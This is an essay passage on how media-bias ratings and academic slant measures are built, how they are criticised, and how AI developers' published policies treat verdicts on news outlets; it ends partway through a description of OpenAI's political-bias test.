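The Bulwark's rating shows how much bias ratings depend on what raters count as left. All three articles that AllSides gave as examples of left bias criticise Trump or his policies. The rating is accurate if opposing the president counts as left-wing, but a conservative who opposes him for conservative reasons would find it odd.

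### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The US government has accused NewsGuard of political bias. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In late 2024, before he became chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media, and that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's work, including its methods, its communications and the identities of its employees and the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then objected. It denies bias and notes that outlets across the political spectrum have attacked its ratings.

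The FTC presents its inquiry as a competition case. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes an investigation into boycotts and other forms of collusion, and MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that 17 organisations received similar demands. The agency also approved a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, two advertising companies that buy ratings, on a condition that in effect stops Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

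In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, arguing that the demand and the merger condition were retaliation for its journalism. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes a Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's role to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". In April the FTC withdrew the demand, telling the court that it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing clients' money based on views about news outlets' accuracy or journalistic standards unless a client explicitly asks. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made its position worse.

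A federal judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures during the case because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and the hearing took place on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked the company's lawyer what kind of harm it had suffered.

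The appeal concerns what the government may do to a rater it considers biased, so a win for either side would be little evidence of whether the ratings are fair. Comparing left-wing and right-wing sites with similar records, to see whether NewsGuard passes one and fails the other, would be more informative than comparing average scores. If conservative sites score lower on average, NewsGuard may be treating them unfairly, or they may fail the criteria more often, and the averages wouldn't show which.

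Ferguson's accusation is also more plausible for some criteria than for others. To pass on corrections, a site generally has to publish at least one a year, which leaves little room for political bias. But the 22 points for avoiding false content depend on whether, "in NewsGuard's judgment", a visitor risks being significantly misled about important topics.

### Quoting a rating

"Experts say the paper leans left" would overstate what a model knows from these ratings. None of the four organisations produces its scores by surveying media scholars, and the people who do the scoring range from trained journalists to volunteers. Goldman distinguishes real experts from people who merely have a reputation for expertise, and a model that defers to a rater because many websites cite it may be relying on reputation again. The model can avoid the problem by naming the rater and describing what they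 did. For The Bulwark, it could write:

In December 2025 AllSides had six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, judge 15 headlines and 7 articles from The Bulwark. Their combined score was −3.57 on a scale from −6 (left) to +6 (right). AllSides labels that score Left, and had previously rated the site Lean Right. The score does not measure accuracy, and it may mostly reflect the site's opposition to Donald Trump, since the examples of left bias that AllSides published were all criticisms of him or his policies.

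A user who disagrees with AllSides about what counts as left can discount that answer. This is harder when a developer uses ratings to choose a model's sources. NewsGuard AI, for example, draws its responses only from 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard's journalists have vetted. This should keep out a good deal of fabricated news, but a user who thinks NewsGuard was wrong to exclude a publisher may never notice it is missing.

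## The case for reporting measurements

Two AllSides reviewers may disagree about whether an article leans left, but they should get the same number if they count how often it cites the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Researchers who measure slant publish their procedure, so anyone who doubts a result can repeat the count, or change one step and see how much it affects the result, which they can't do with a panel discussion.

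A fixed procedure can also produce results that people on either side find unwelcome. Such results are worth reporting because they can differ from an outlet's reputation. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, the 2005 UCLA study that AllSides cites, Groseclose and Milyo placed the Wall Street Journal's news pages well to the left of the New York Times, although the Journal's editorials are conservative. They also found that National Public Radio (NPR), which conservatives often call an extreme case of liberal bias, was about level with Newsweek. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) found that a newspaper's owner has little to do with its slant, although critics on the left often blame the owner.

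Both pairs of researchers compare the news with speeches in Congress, and Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, name them as the prominent examples of that approach. Other researchers measure which stories outlets cover, or in what tone. Reporting one of these figures requires knowing how it was calculated.

### Scoring outlets by the groups they cite

Groseclose and Milyo wanted to put news outlets and politicians on the same scale. They started with ratings of members of Congress by Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobby group. The ADA selects a set of votes each year and calculates how often each member took the liberal side, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). A high score is harder to get in some years than in others, so Groseclose and Milyo used scores adjusted to be comparable across years and between the House and the Senate. On this adjusted scale, the average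 Republican of the 1990s scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3.

Next they took a list of 200 prominent think tanks and policy groups, which included lobby groups such as the National Rifle Association. Research assistants searched ten years of the Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, for members who cited these groups. They then searched the news coverage of 20 outlets for citations of the same groups, leaving out editorials, letters and book reviews. They skipped citations in which the speaker only criticised the group or gave it a label such as "conservative", to count only cases where the speaker treated it as a disinterested expert. About half the data came from assistants who supported Al Gore in the 2000 election and half from supporters of George W. Bush.

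A group's position depended on which members of Congress cited it, so nobody had to decide whether the group was left-wing. Members who cited the Heritage Foundation had an average score of 20.0, those who cited the Brookings Institution 53.3, and those who cited the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities 88.3. The method occasionally gives odd results. The average for the American Civil Liberties Union was only 49.8, partly because Mitch McConnell, a conservative senator, kept citing its opposition to a campaign finance bill.

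To turn citations into scores, Groseclose and Milyo assume that a speaker with score x gets a benefit of aⱼ + bⱼx, plus a random amount, from citing group j. The number aⱼ is the group's general appeal, which might come from a reputation for good research. The number bⱼ is how much that appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. Given a standard assumption about the random part, the chance that the speaker cites group j is

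exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖx)

where exp(z) means e raised to the power z and the sum runs over all the groups. For a member of Congress x is known, so the citations show what a and b must be for each group. For an outlet x is unknown, and a computer finds the value that best fits the outlet's citations.

In an invented example, a conservative group has a = 0 and b = 0, and a liberal group has a = −2 and b = 0.04. A speaker with score x then cites the liberal group exp(−2 + 0.04x) times as often as the conservative one. At x = 50 this is exp(0) = 1, so a centrist cites them equally. The average Democrat, at 84.3, gives the liberal group about 80% of citations, and the average Republican, at 16.1, gives it about 20%.

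Suppose a newspaper cites the liberal group 200 times and the conservative group 100 times. Its score, x, must satisfy exp(−2 + 0.04x) = 2, so x = (2 + 0.693) / 0.04 = 67.3. This is about the score of Constance Morella, the most liberal Republican in Groseclose and Milyo's data. With only 300 citations, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of a chance error) would be about 3 points.

The model can place groups only relative to one another. The published b is 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute and 0.038 for Brookings, with Heritage fixed at zero. Brookings therefore appeals more to liberals than the American Enterprise Institute does, but the numbers would be the same if the American Enterprise Institute were moderately left-wing and Brookings were far left.

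### The published scores

| Outlet (news content only) | Score | Standard error | Length of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 85.1 | 3.9 | 4 months |
| New York Times | 73.7 | 1.6 | 10 months |
| CBS Evening News | 73.7 | 1.6 | 13½ years |
| Los Angeles Times | 70.0 | 2.2 | 6 months |
| Washington Post | 66.6 | 2.5 | 4 months |
| CBS Early Show | 66.6 | 4.0 | 3½ years |
| NPR Morning Edition | 66.3 | 1.0 | 11½ years |
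| Newsweek | 66.3 | 1.8 | 8 years |
| U.S. News and World Report | 65.8 | 1.8 | 8 years |
| Time | 65.4 | 4.8 | 2 years |
| NBC Today Show | 64.0 | 2.5 | 6 years |
| USA Today | 63.4 | 2.7 | 8 months |
| NBC Nightly News | 61.6 | 1.8 | 6½ years |
| ABC World News Tonight | 61.0 | 1.7 | 9½ years |
| Drudge Report | 60.4 | 3.1 | 2 years |
| ABC Good Morning America | 56.1 | 3.2 | 6 years |
| CNN NewsNight | 56.0 | 4.1 | 2 years |
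| PBS NewsHour | 55.8 | 2.3 | 3½ years |
| Fox News Special Report | 39.7 | 1.9 | 5 years |
| Washington Times | 35.4 | 2.7 | 4 months |

Groseclose and Milyo put the centrist American voter at 50.1. This is the average score in Congress from 1995 to 1999, after they gave more weight to senators from larger states and added imaginary liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members. Eighteen of the 20 outlets are to the left of that point, which they call a strong liberal bias. Only four (the Journal, the Times, CBS Evening News and the Los Angeles Times) are closer to the average Democrat than to the centre.

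The Journal's score was the biggest surprise. Groseclose and Milyo defend it by pointing out that the newspaper's conservative editorials did not count toward it. They also cite Lott and Hassett's study of economic headlines, in which the Journal was the second most liberal of ten newspapers, and a poll in which 29% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans trusted the Journal. The headline study is useful support because it used a different method, but the poll is weaker evidence since it measured the newspaper's reputation.

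The Drudge Report, a site with a conservative reputation, scored 60.4. The site mostly links to other outlets' stories, and only five of its 311 citations came from articles by its founder, Matt Drudge. The score therefore reflects the mainstream articles he linked to, and is little evidence of how he wrote their headlines or why he chose them.

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2003), an earlier draft of the paper, placed Drudge differently. It covered eight outlets and analysed them twice, once counting each citation of a group and once counting each sentence the group supplied. Drudge was the most centrist of the eight by sentences, with a score of 44.9, and second to Fox's Special Report by citations, with 54.7. These scores can't be compared directly with Drudge's published score of 60.4 because the draft used an older scale, on which Senator Joe Lieberman scored 66.3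 instead of 74.2. The draft also used a different centre, the median member of the House, at 39.0. In the published ranking, Drudge is the fourth most centrist of 20 outlets, although the top five are too close for the data to separate.

The published paper relies on citations alone, for several reasons. Long quotations distort a count of sentences. One obscure institute, for example, was the 13th most cited group in Congress by sentences but the 58th by citations. Groseclose and Milyo also object that the sentence counts sometimes clash with common wisdom, for example by making the Washington Times more liberal than Good Morning America. This may well be a sensible reason to distrust the sentence counts, but it means that Groseclose and Milyo chose their main measure partly because it fit the outlets' reputations better. The agreement between the published ranking and those reputations is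 therefore less impressive than it looks.

### Do reporters and politicians cite groups for the same reasons?

Some common objections to the study fail. Its method matches each news outlet to legislators who cite the listed groups in similar proportions. Listing too many conservative groups would not make the news look more conservative, because it would add conservative citations in Congress too. Republican control of Congress for most of the period also matters little, because extra speaking time does not change the proportions in which legislators cite the groups.

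Nyhan makes a more serious objection in *The problems with the Groseclose/Milyo study of media bias*. The model uses politicians' citations to interpret reporters' citations, which works only if both choose groups in the same way. But a senator usually wants support for a position she already holds, while a reporter may want someone who understands the tax code. If liberal groups employ more technical experts, reporters will cite them more often than an equally liberal senator would, and the method will count the difference as slant.

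In the two-group example, suppose a centrist newspaper cites the liberal group one and a half times as often as the conservative one, only because the liberal group has better tax experts. The newspaper's score would be (2 + 0.405) / 0.04 = 60.1, ten points to the left of where it should be. The published scores average 62.6, about 12 points left of the centre, so an effect of this size would account for most of the gap.

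Groseclose and Milyo reply that the error could be in either direction. For example, Lott and Hassett think the Times quotes academics in favour of gun control and gun dealers or the National Rifle Association in response, which would make the newspaper look more conservative than it is. Groseclose and Milyo also tested the objection by adding a term to the model for signs of scholarly quality: whether a group invites the public to join, whether it calls its staff "fellows" or something similar, and whether its headquarters are away from K Street, the Washington street known for its lobbyists. This changed the average score by less than three points.

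Nyhan (2012) replies in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* that these signs measure expertise poorly, because some conservative groups copied the titles and structure of older research institutes without the scholarship. The first two signs would put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation. If the signs do not identify the real experts, adding them to the model would change little even if Nyhan's objection were correct. The test therefore weakens his objection only somewhat.

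The two professions could differ in more than expertise. Nyhan notes that the Heritage Foundation works hard to get its material to legislators, so members of Congress may cite it more than reporters do. Reporters also balance their sources in ways the count misses. The liberal group Media Matters, whose critique Nyhan quotes, gives the example of a story with a member of Congress on one side and a think-tank scholar on the other. Only the scholar counts, so a balanced story adds to the outlet's measured slant. Similarly, a story about racism may quote the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the third most cited group in the news sample, and no opposing group, because no respectable group takes the opposite side.

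The sample dates are also a problem. Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, complained that the researchers had judged the Journal on four months of 2002 but CBS on more than 12 years. Most of the newspaper samples also come from the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nyhan points out that reporters then quoted the Bush administration constantly, and might balance an official with Amnesty International. The study would count only Amnesty in such a story.

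John Gasper later reanalysed the same data in rolling four-year periods. In his abstract, reproduced by the political science site Good Authority, he reports that every outlet he analysed looked more moderate or more conservative in later periods, and concludes that the finding of strong liberal bias "seems suspect". This drift cannot explain the Journal's high score, because the Journal's whole sample comes from the later years. But that four-month sample could be unusual for other reasons. Early 2002 was the height of the Enron accounting scandal, and a business newspaper might have quoted consumer groups more than usual. The standard error of 3.9 accounts for the small number of citations but not for an unusual choice of months.

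These objections make the outlets' distance from the centre much less certain than the standard errors suggest, but they don't show that the outlets were centrist. The order of the outlets is somewhat more reliable, because a habit that all reporters share would move every outlet in the same direction. But the order still depends on outlets having similar habits and samples from similar periods, so "the Times is to the left of Special Report" is a much safer claim than "the Journal is to the left of the Times".

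### From media scores to public opinion

In his 2011 book *Left Turn*, Groseclose used the scores to estimate what Americans would think if the media were not biased. He concluded that the average voter would score about 25 instead of about 50, and that John McCain would have beaten Barack Obama in 2008.

Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose’s Left Turn*, object that he builds each estimate on earlier estimates. Votes in Congress give politicians' positions, which give the groups' positions, which give the outlets' positions. A separate calculation gives voters' positions. Groseclose then assumes that people's opinions are a weighted average of their natural opinions and the media's, with a weight of λ on the media. The natural opinion is therefore

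(observed opinion − λ × media position) / (1 − λ)

Errors grow at this last step. In an invented example where voters are at 50, the media are at 60 and λ is 0.7, the natural opinion is (50 − 42) / 0.3 = 26.7. If the media are really at 57, it is 33.7. A three-point error in the media's position, about as large as the change from the tests of scholarly quality, becomes a seven-point error in the natural opinion. The value of λ is also doubtful. Gross and colleagues report that one experiment Groseclose praises implies a λ above 1, which makes no sense for a weighted average. He attributes this to sampling noise but does not calculate how much noise there was.

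They add that Groseclose allows for bias only in the media and assumes that politicians and policy groups represent the public's range of views. But if moderately liberal politicians had few groups they liked and cited centrist ones instead, the centrist groups would seem liberal, and so would any newspaper that cited them.

A model shouldn't treat the weakness of *Left Turn* as a refutation of the 2005 scores, because the weighted average appears only in the book. The scores do share the book's earlier steps, including the assumption about politicians and groups. A user who asks whether the media move the country to the left is asking about every step in the argument, so the model should answer much less confidently than if the user had asked which groups the Times cited in 2002.

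### Scoring newspapers by their phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro used software to search 433 daily newspapers for partisan language, instead of relying on think tanks. These newspapers made up 74% of total daily circulation in the United States. Their standard example is the federal tax on the assets of people who have died, which Republicans in Congress called the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times in 2005. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". At the more conservative Washington Times, the ratio was 1.3.

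A formula picked the phrases. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and let R′ and D′ be the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

This is the chi-squared statistic, except that the textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which does not affect the ranking. It is zero if both parties use the phrase at the same rate and grows as their rates diverge. It also ranks phrases higher when they have enough uses to rule out chance.

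If the parties speak equally often and the phrase is rare, the textbook version is very close to (R − D)² / (R + D), where R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic uses. For "death tax" this gives 330² / 400 ≈ 272, and for "estate tax" 149² / 241 ≈ 92. A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat used scores 1, whereas a simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have put it at the top of the list.

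Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped phrases that newspapers rarely use, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and some that they use very often. They kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases with the highest values. "War on terror" and "personal accounts" were classified as Republican, and "war in Iraq" and "private accounts" as Democratic. Some of these phrases match known party strategy. In a 2005 memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts" when discussing Social Security.

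Turning phrases into a score takes two steps. For each phrase, Gentzkow and Shapiro fit a straight line, f = a + by, across the members of Congress. Here f is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases a member used, and y is Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's district or state. They then find the value of y that best fits a newspaper's use of all 1,000 phrases:

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

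Suppose we use only two of the listed phrases, "death tax", whose line is f = 0.04y, and "estate tax", whose line is f = 0.05 − 0.04y. In one newspaper, "death tax" makes up 1.8% of the listed phrases and "estate tax" 3%. "Death tax" alone would give y = 0.45, and "estate tax" alone would give y = 0.50. Because the lines are equally steep, the formula gives the average, 0.475, so the newspaper writes like a politician whose district gave Bush 47.5% of the vote. If one line were steeper, its phrase would count for more.

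The average newspaper scored 0.473 on Gentzkow and Shapiro's index, while Bush won slightly more than half the national vote. They say that the index compares newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting, and they do not conclude from the gap that newspapers lean left.

The index is also noisy. When they applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with how the members' districts voted was 0.61. Squaring this gives 0.37, so they estimate that about 63% of the variation in newspapers' scores is likely to be noise. Such errors largely average out across hundreds of newspapers, but they make any single newspaper's score unreliable. Readers' ratings of newspapers on the website Mondo Times had a correlation of only 0.40 with the index, although the readers were also judging the opinion pages.

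Some of the errors have obvious causes. The phrase "African American" strongly predicts liberal views in Congress. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, used it so often that its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the newspaper. They also checked where seven of the phrases appeared, and found that about 71% of uses were in the newspapers' own news stories. But "death tax" was in quotation marks 36% of the time, and about half its uses were in opinion pieces that the search had failed to exclude. Quotations count toward the score, so a newspaper looks more Republican when it accurately quotes a Republican senator on the death tax.

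Nyhan considers this method a better starting point than counting think tank citations. Groseclose has told his critics that the two methods agree, but Nyhan finds that the agreement depends on which of six shared outlets is left out. The correlation is 0.94 without the Journal and −0.90 without the Washington Times.

### Readers and owners

Gentzkow and Shapiro built their index to find out why newspapers differ, and it suits that purpose better than judging a single newspaper. They compared each newspaper's slant with the vote in its local market. Where Bush's share was 10 points higher, slant was 0.015 higher, over a third of a standard deviation. Newspapers might have caused this pattern by persuading their readers. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted the vote from local church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to affect, and got a similar result.

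Owners mattered much less than readers' politics. Newspapers with the same owner tend to have a similar slant, but companies often own several papers in the same region, and the similarity almost disappeared once Gentzkow and Shapiro allowed for the state and the local vote. Among newspapers in the same state, they attribute 22% of the variation in slant to readers' politics and 4% to owners, and the figure for owners is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If 63% of the variation is noise, readers' politics may account for more than half of the rest.

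They also estimate that the average newspaper's slant is close to the one that would earn it the most money, and they find no economically significant bias "relative to the benchmark of profit maximization". A reader who is worried about bias would not usually choose that benchmark, because a newspaper that makes money by telling its readers what they want to hear may still fall short of several standards of good journalism.

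The 4% figure should not always reassure a user who suspects an owner of interfering, because the index combines a year's coverage of many topics and owners may care about only a few. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which found more favourable coverage in newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from it.

### Slant is not error

Neither Groseclose and Milyo's method nor Gentzkow and Shapiro's involves checking facts. Groseclose and Milyo would give a newspaper that misquoted every think tank it cited the same score as one that quoted them all correctly. Gentzkow and Shapiro's software counts "estate tax" the same way whether the story is true or false.

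Groseclose and Milyo write that their definition of bias has nothing to do with honesty or accuracy, and suggest that readers who dislike the word substitute "slant". They argue that slant matters more than inaccuracy because journalists rarely invent things but constantly choose which true things to report. In March 2002, for example, the New York Times reported that the IRS was auditing more of the working poor and fewer people who earned over $100,000. That month the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses. Both stories were accurate, but a liberal would be more likely to mention the audits and a conservative the opera houses.

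Groseclose and Milyo are probably right that journalists select facts more often than they invent them. But a slant score cannot show whether a selection was bad. Judging that the Times should have given the audits less space requires a standard for how much the audits mattered, and the average speech in Congress is a poor substitute. Groseclose and Milyo imagine a case in which most of the facts about free trade favour it, but moderates in Congress believe it is harmful and mostly mention its problems. Under their definition of bias, an unbiased journalist would have to do the same. They concede that reporting a representative set of the facts is perhaps a better ideal for journalists, but think it nearly impossible to measure.

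Gross and colleagues accuse *Left Turn* of sliding between these two meanings. Its marketing suggests that the media distort the news, but the book measures only how the media differ from the public. They compare this with a company whose staff do not resemble the population, which may be a reason to look for discrimination but does not prove it.

The centre also moves with the politicians who define it, as it does on Ad Fontes Media's scale. Groseclose and Milyo's centre shifts from 50.1 to 54.0 if they define it by the Congresses of 1975 to 1994 instead of those that followed the Republican victory in 1994. Fox's Special Report then falls from the fifth most centrist outlet to the fifteenth. Groseclose and Milyo also accept that nearly all 20 outlets might be right of centre by world standards. Nyhan concludes that the centre "has no monopoly on truth" and that the press should not follow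 it slavishly.

A model can still report these measurements, provided that it names the benchmark and leaves out the accusation. If a user asked about the Wall Street Journal, it might write:

Groseclose and Milyo compared the research and lobby groups that the Wall Street Journal's news pages cited in the first four months of 2002 with those that members of Congress cited. The news pages scored 85.1 on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), about the same as the average Democrat in Congress. The score excludes the Journal's conservative editorials and does not measure accuracy. Critics argue that reporters and politicians choose sources for different reasons, which could make the news pages look more liberal than they were.

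The user may reasonably ask whether this still applies to the Journal, since News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's company, bought the paper's publisher in 2007. Gentzkow and Shapiro's results might suggest that a new owner makes little difference, but they left the Journal out of that analysis because it has no local market. Only a count of recent articles would answer the question.

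## The case for giving the arguments and no verdict

Even with a new count of the Wall Street Journal's sources, readers would disagree about which sources the newspaper should use. A model could give them the count and the best arguments from the newspaper's critics and defenders, and let them reach their own verdict. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their models, ChatGPT and Claude, come close to requiring this.

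One reason for the policy is that reasonable people apply different norms. Two readers can count a newspaper's fact-checks correctly and still disagree about which candidate it favours. A model that calls the newspaper biased has chosen between their norms on the user's behalf, probably without telling the user. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post report (Schaul, 2026), quotes the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall, who thinks that for most political questions people have to start with the facts and then add their own values.

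### The argument from scale

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives another reason. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. If 1,000 people ask whether Fox News is biased, some are regular viewers who wonder what they are missing, some are students, and some want to win a family argument. Most of them could use the evidence, whether or not they would agree with a verdict.

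Columnists also give verdicts on the press, but different columnists make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 columnists each place a network on a 100-point scale, and each is typically wrong by 10 points in a random direction. Their average will typically be wrong by 10 / √1000, or about 0.3 points. If 1,000 people instead ask one model that is wrong by 10 points, they all get the same error.

A large audience alone doesn't justify withholding a verdict, though. Suppose a correct verdict does each user one unit of good, a wrong one does one unit of harm, and the model is right with probability p. The expected benefit for N users is N(2p − 1). This is positive for any N whenever p is above one half, because a larger audience multiplies the good and the harm equally.

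The argument therefore needs a further premise, that an error does extra harm when everyone shares it. If that extra harm is c units per user, a verdict is worth giving only when

p > (1 + c) / (2 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c is 0, 67% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 2. There is good reason to think c is above zero. People often discover they are wrong about a newspaper by talking to someone who disagrees, and they will meet fewer such people if everyone has asked the same model. Anthropic warns of this "homogenization of views".

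A shared error does more harm when more users believe the model. Schaul reports a March 2026 survey by the Polarization Research Lab in which nearly half of Americans said they used AI for news at least occasionally, but few used it directly to understand politics. The lab's director, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, says that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral. If that is right, a model's verdict on Fox News would currently sway fewer people than the number who use the model suggests.

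By the same formula, the argument fails when a model has good evidence that a website invents its stories, because p is then close to 1. Even if c were 9, the threshold would be only 91%, so the model should warn people. Failing to warn a million users would also be a mistake at scale. The argument is much stronger for an ordinary newspaper whose critics and defenders both have a point.

A model that always puts the critics' case first, or always gives their best argument and the defenders' second-best, also influences a million users in the same direction, even if it never states a verdict.

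### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public account of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to answer factual questions from the evidence, and to give the context of moral questions, generally without taking a stance. "Is Fox News biased?" is partly about whether the channel sits to the right of the average member of Congress, which is a factual question, and partly about whether a news channel can sit there and still be fair, which is closer to a moral one. A model that followed these rules could describe the channel's slant without judging whether it is unfair.

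When a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants models to present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". In arguments about a news outlet's bias, acceptance and evidence can conflict. For example, critics often blame a newspaper's owner for its slant, but Gentzkow and Shapiro found little support for that theory.

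Suppose 60% of the people with an opinion about a newspaper blame its owner, and the evidence gives that theory a 10% chance of being right. In a 300-word answer, the theory would get 180 words if space were divided by acceptance and 30 if it were divided by evidence. A simple average would be 105, but OpenAI does not specify any weights. For a question of fact, there is a strong case for about 30 words, plus a sentence on how common the theory is.

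A view's "acceptance" also varies by group. Most Democrats trust CNN and most Republicans distrust it, so the view that gets the most space depends on which group the model uses to measure acceptance. OpenAI narrows the choice by favouring views that reliable sources support. That helps with most topics, but it is circular when the user asks whether a news source is reliable, because the model must first choose which sources to trust.

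OpenAI does not allow its models to avoid the question. It calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. For a news outlet, the status quo is probably its existing reputation. A user who asks about CNN and gets no answer will keep believing whatever they had already heard.

Another part of the *Model Spec* weighs against withholding a verdict. OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A model that is probably right about a newspaper's slant should therefore give its answer with a hedge. The ranking doesn't help much with whether to call the newspaper "biased", because that question has no right answer until someone chooses a norm to judge the coverage against.

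Many users build their own verdict into the question, for example by asking why CNN is so unfair to Republicans. The October 2025 rules already bar models from changing the facts to suit the user's wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks why Disney makes CNN so liberal, the model can correct the false premise by pointing out that Disney doesn't own CNN. But with an unsupported premise, such as that CNN is unfair, the model would be giving a verdict on the network whether it corrected the premise or accepted it. It can instead point out the assumption and describe the evidence for and against it.

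Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change these defaults. One of OpenAI's examples of acceptable behaviour is a model that argues against affirmative action because a developer told it to, although the user may not know about the instruction. A newspaper could presumably have its subscribers' chatbot defend its coverage in the same way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates the company's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. People who use another company's product don't have that assurance.

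### Even-handedness and vagueness at Anthropic

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The preference for neutral terms is a reason to describe a news outlet's "slant" instead of its "bias". The rule against unsolicited opinions applies less when someone asks whether Fox News is biased, because they have asked for an opinion.

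The same document's honesty norms prohibit "epistemic cowardice", which Anthropic defines as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". The two rules can seem to conflict. A model may seem partisan if it writes that Fox News is biased, but it may break the rule against epistemic cowardice if it writes that opinions differ.

The rules are easier to reconcile because Anthropic also allows Claude to withhold its opinions as long as it doesn't deceive anyone, and wants it to be open about any part of a request it declines. Claude could therefore provide the evidence and explain that it won't give an overall verdict because the answer depends on the user's standard of fairness, which is more than just saying that the question is complicated.

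Anthropic also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implication. If nearly all the evidence about a newspaper supports one side, an answer that gives each side a paragraph of equal length would imply that the evidence is evenly divided. That answer would be dishonest by Anthropic's standards even if every sentence in it were true.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a training method that rewards models for answers that fit certain character traits. One trait is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as either conservative or liberal from its answers. But some accurate claims about a news outlet are made mostly by conservatives or mostly by liberals, and a model that has learned to hide any leaning may soften them.

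The developers have their own reasons to prefer models that don't give verdicts. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic asks Claude to consider the harm its answers could do to the company. NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission shows how expensive verdicts on the press can be. The policy may still be right, but these motives are a reason to judge it by its benefits to users rather than by how many companies have adopted it.

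### Grok and the federal government

A developer can also supply the verdict in advance. In July 2025, xAI used a system prompt to instruct its model Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The instruction is a sensible reminder that columnists have opinions, but it is nearly useless for answering questions about outlets because it gives the same answer for a financial newswire and a party newsletter. It also makes the model discount what one outlet writes about another, but not what a politician or an anonymous account writes about either.

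Developers can probably go further and set a model's position on a single subject. In the Post's test, Grok gave mostly left-leaning or mixed answers, but its position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that this matches the public stance of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, and suggests that someone intervened. One answer is weak evidence of intervention. But a developer could use the same method to set a model's position on a newspaper that had annoyed the company's owner, and users would have trouble detecting it.

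Also in July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". It requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", in the words Schaul quotes, and sets out two principles. Models should seek the truth, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

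The order does not seem to forbid a verdict on Fox News when a user asks for one, since the user has then prompted it. The ban also covers only what developers do on purpose, and a model may pick up a low opinion of Fox News from its training text without anyone intending it. But a company with federal customers still has a clear reason to avoid verdicts the administration would dislike. Schaul reports that Democrats fear the order will tilt AI to the right.

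### How developers test for neutrality

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 prompts. It wrote five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) by looking for five faults:

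- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
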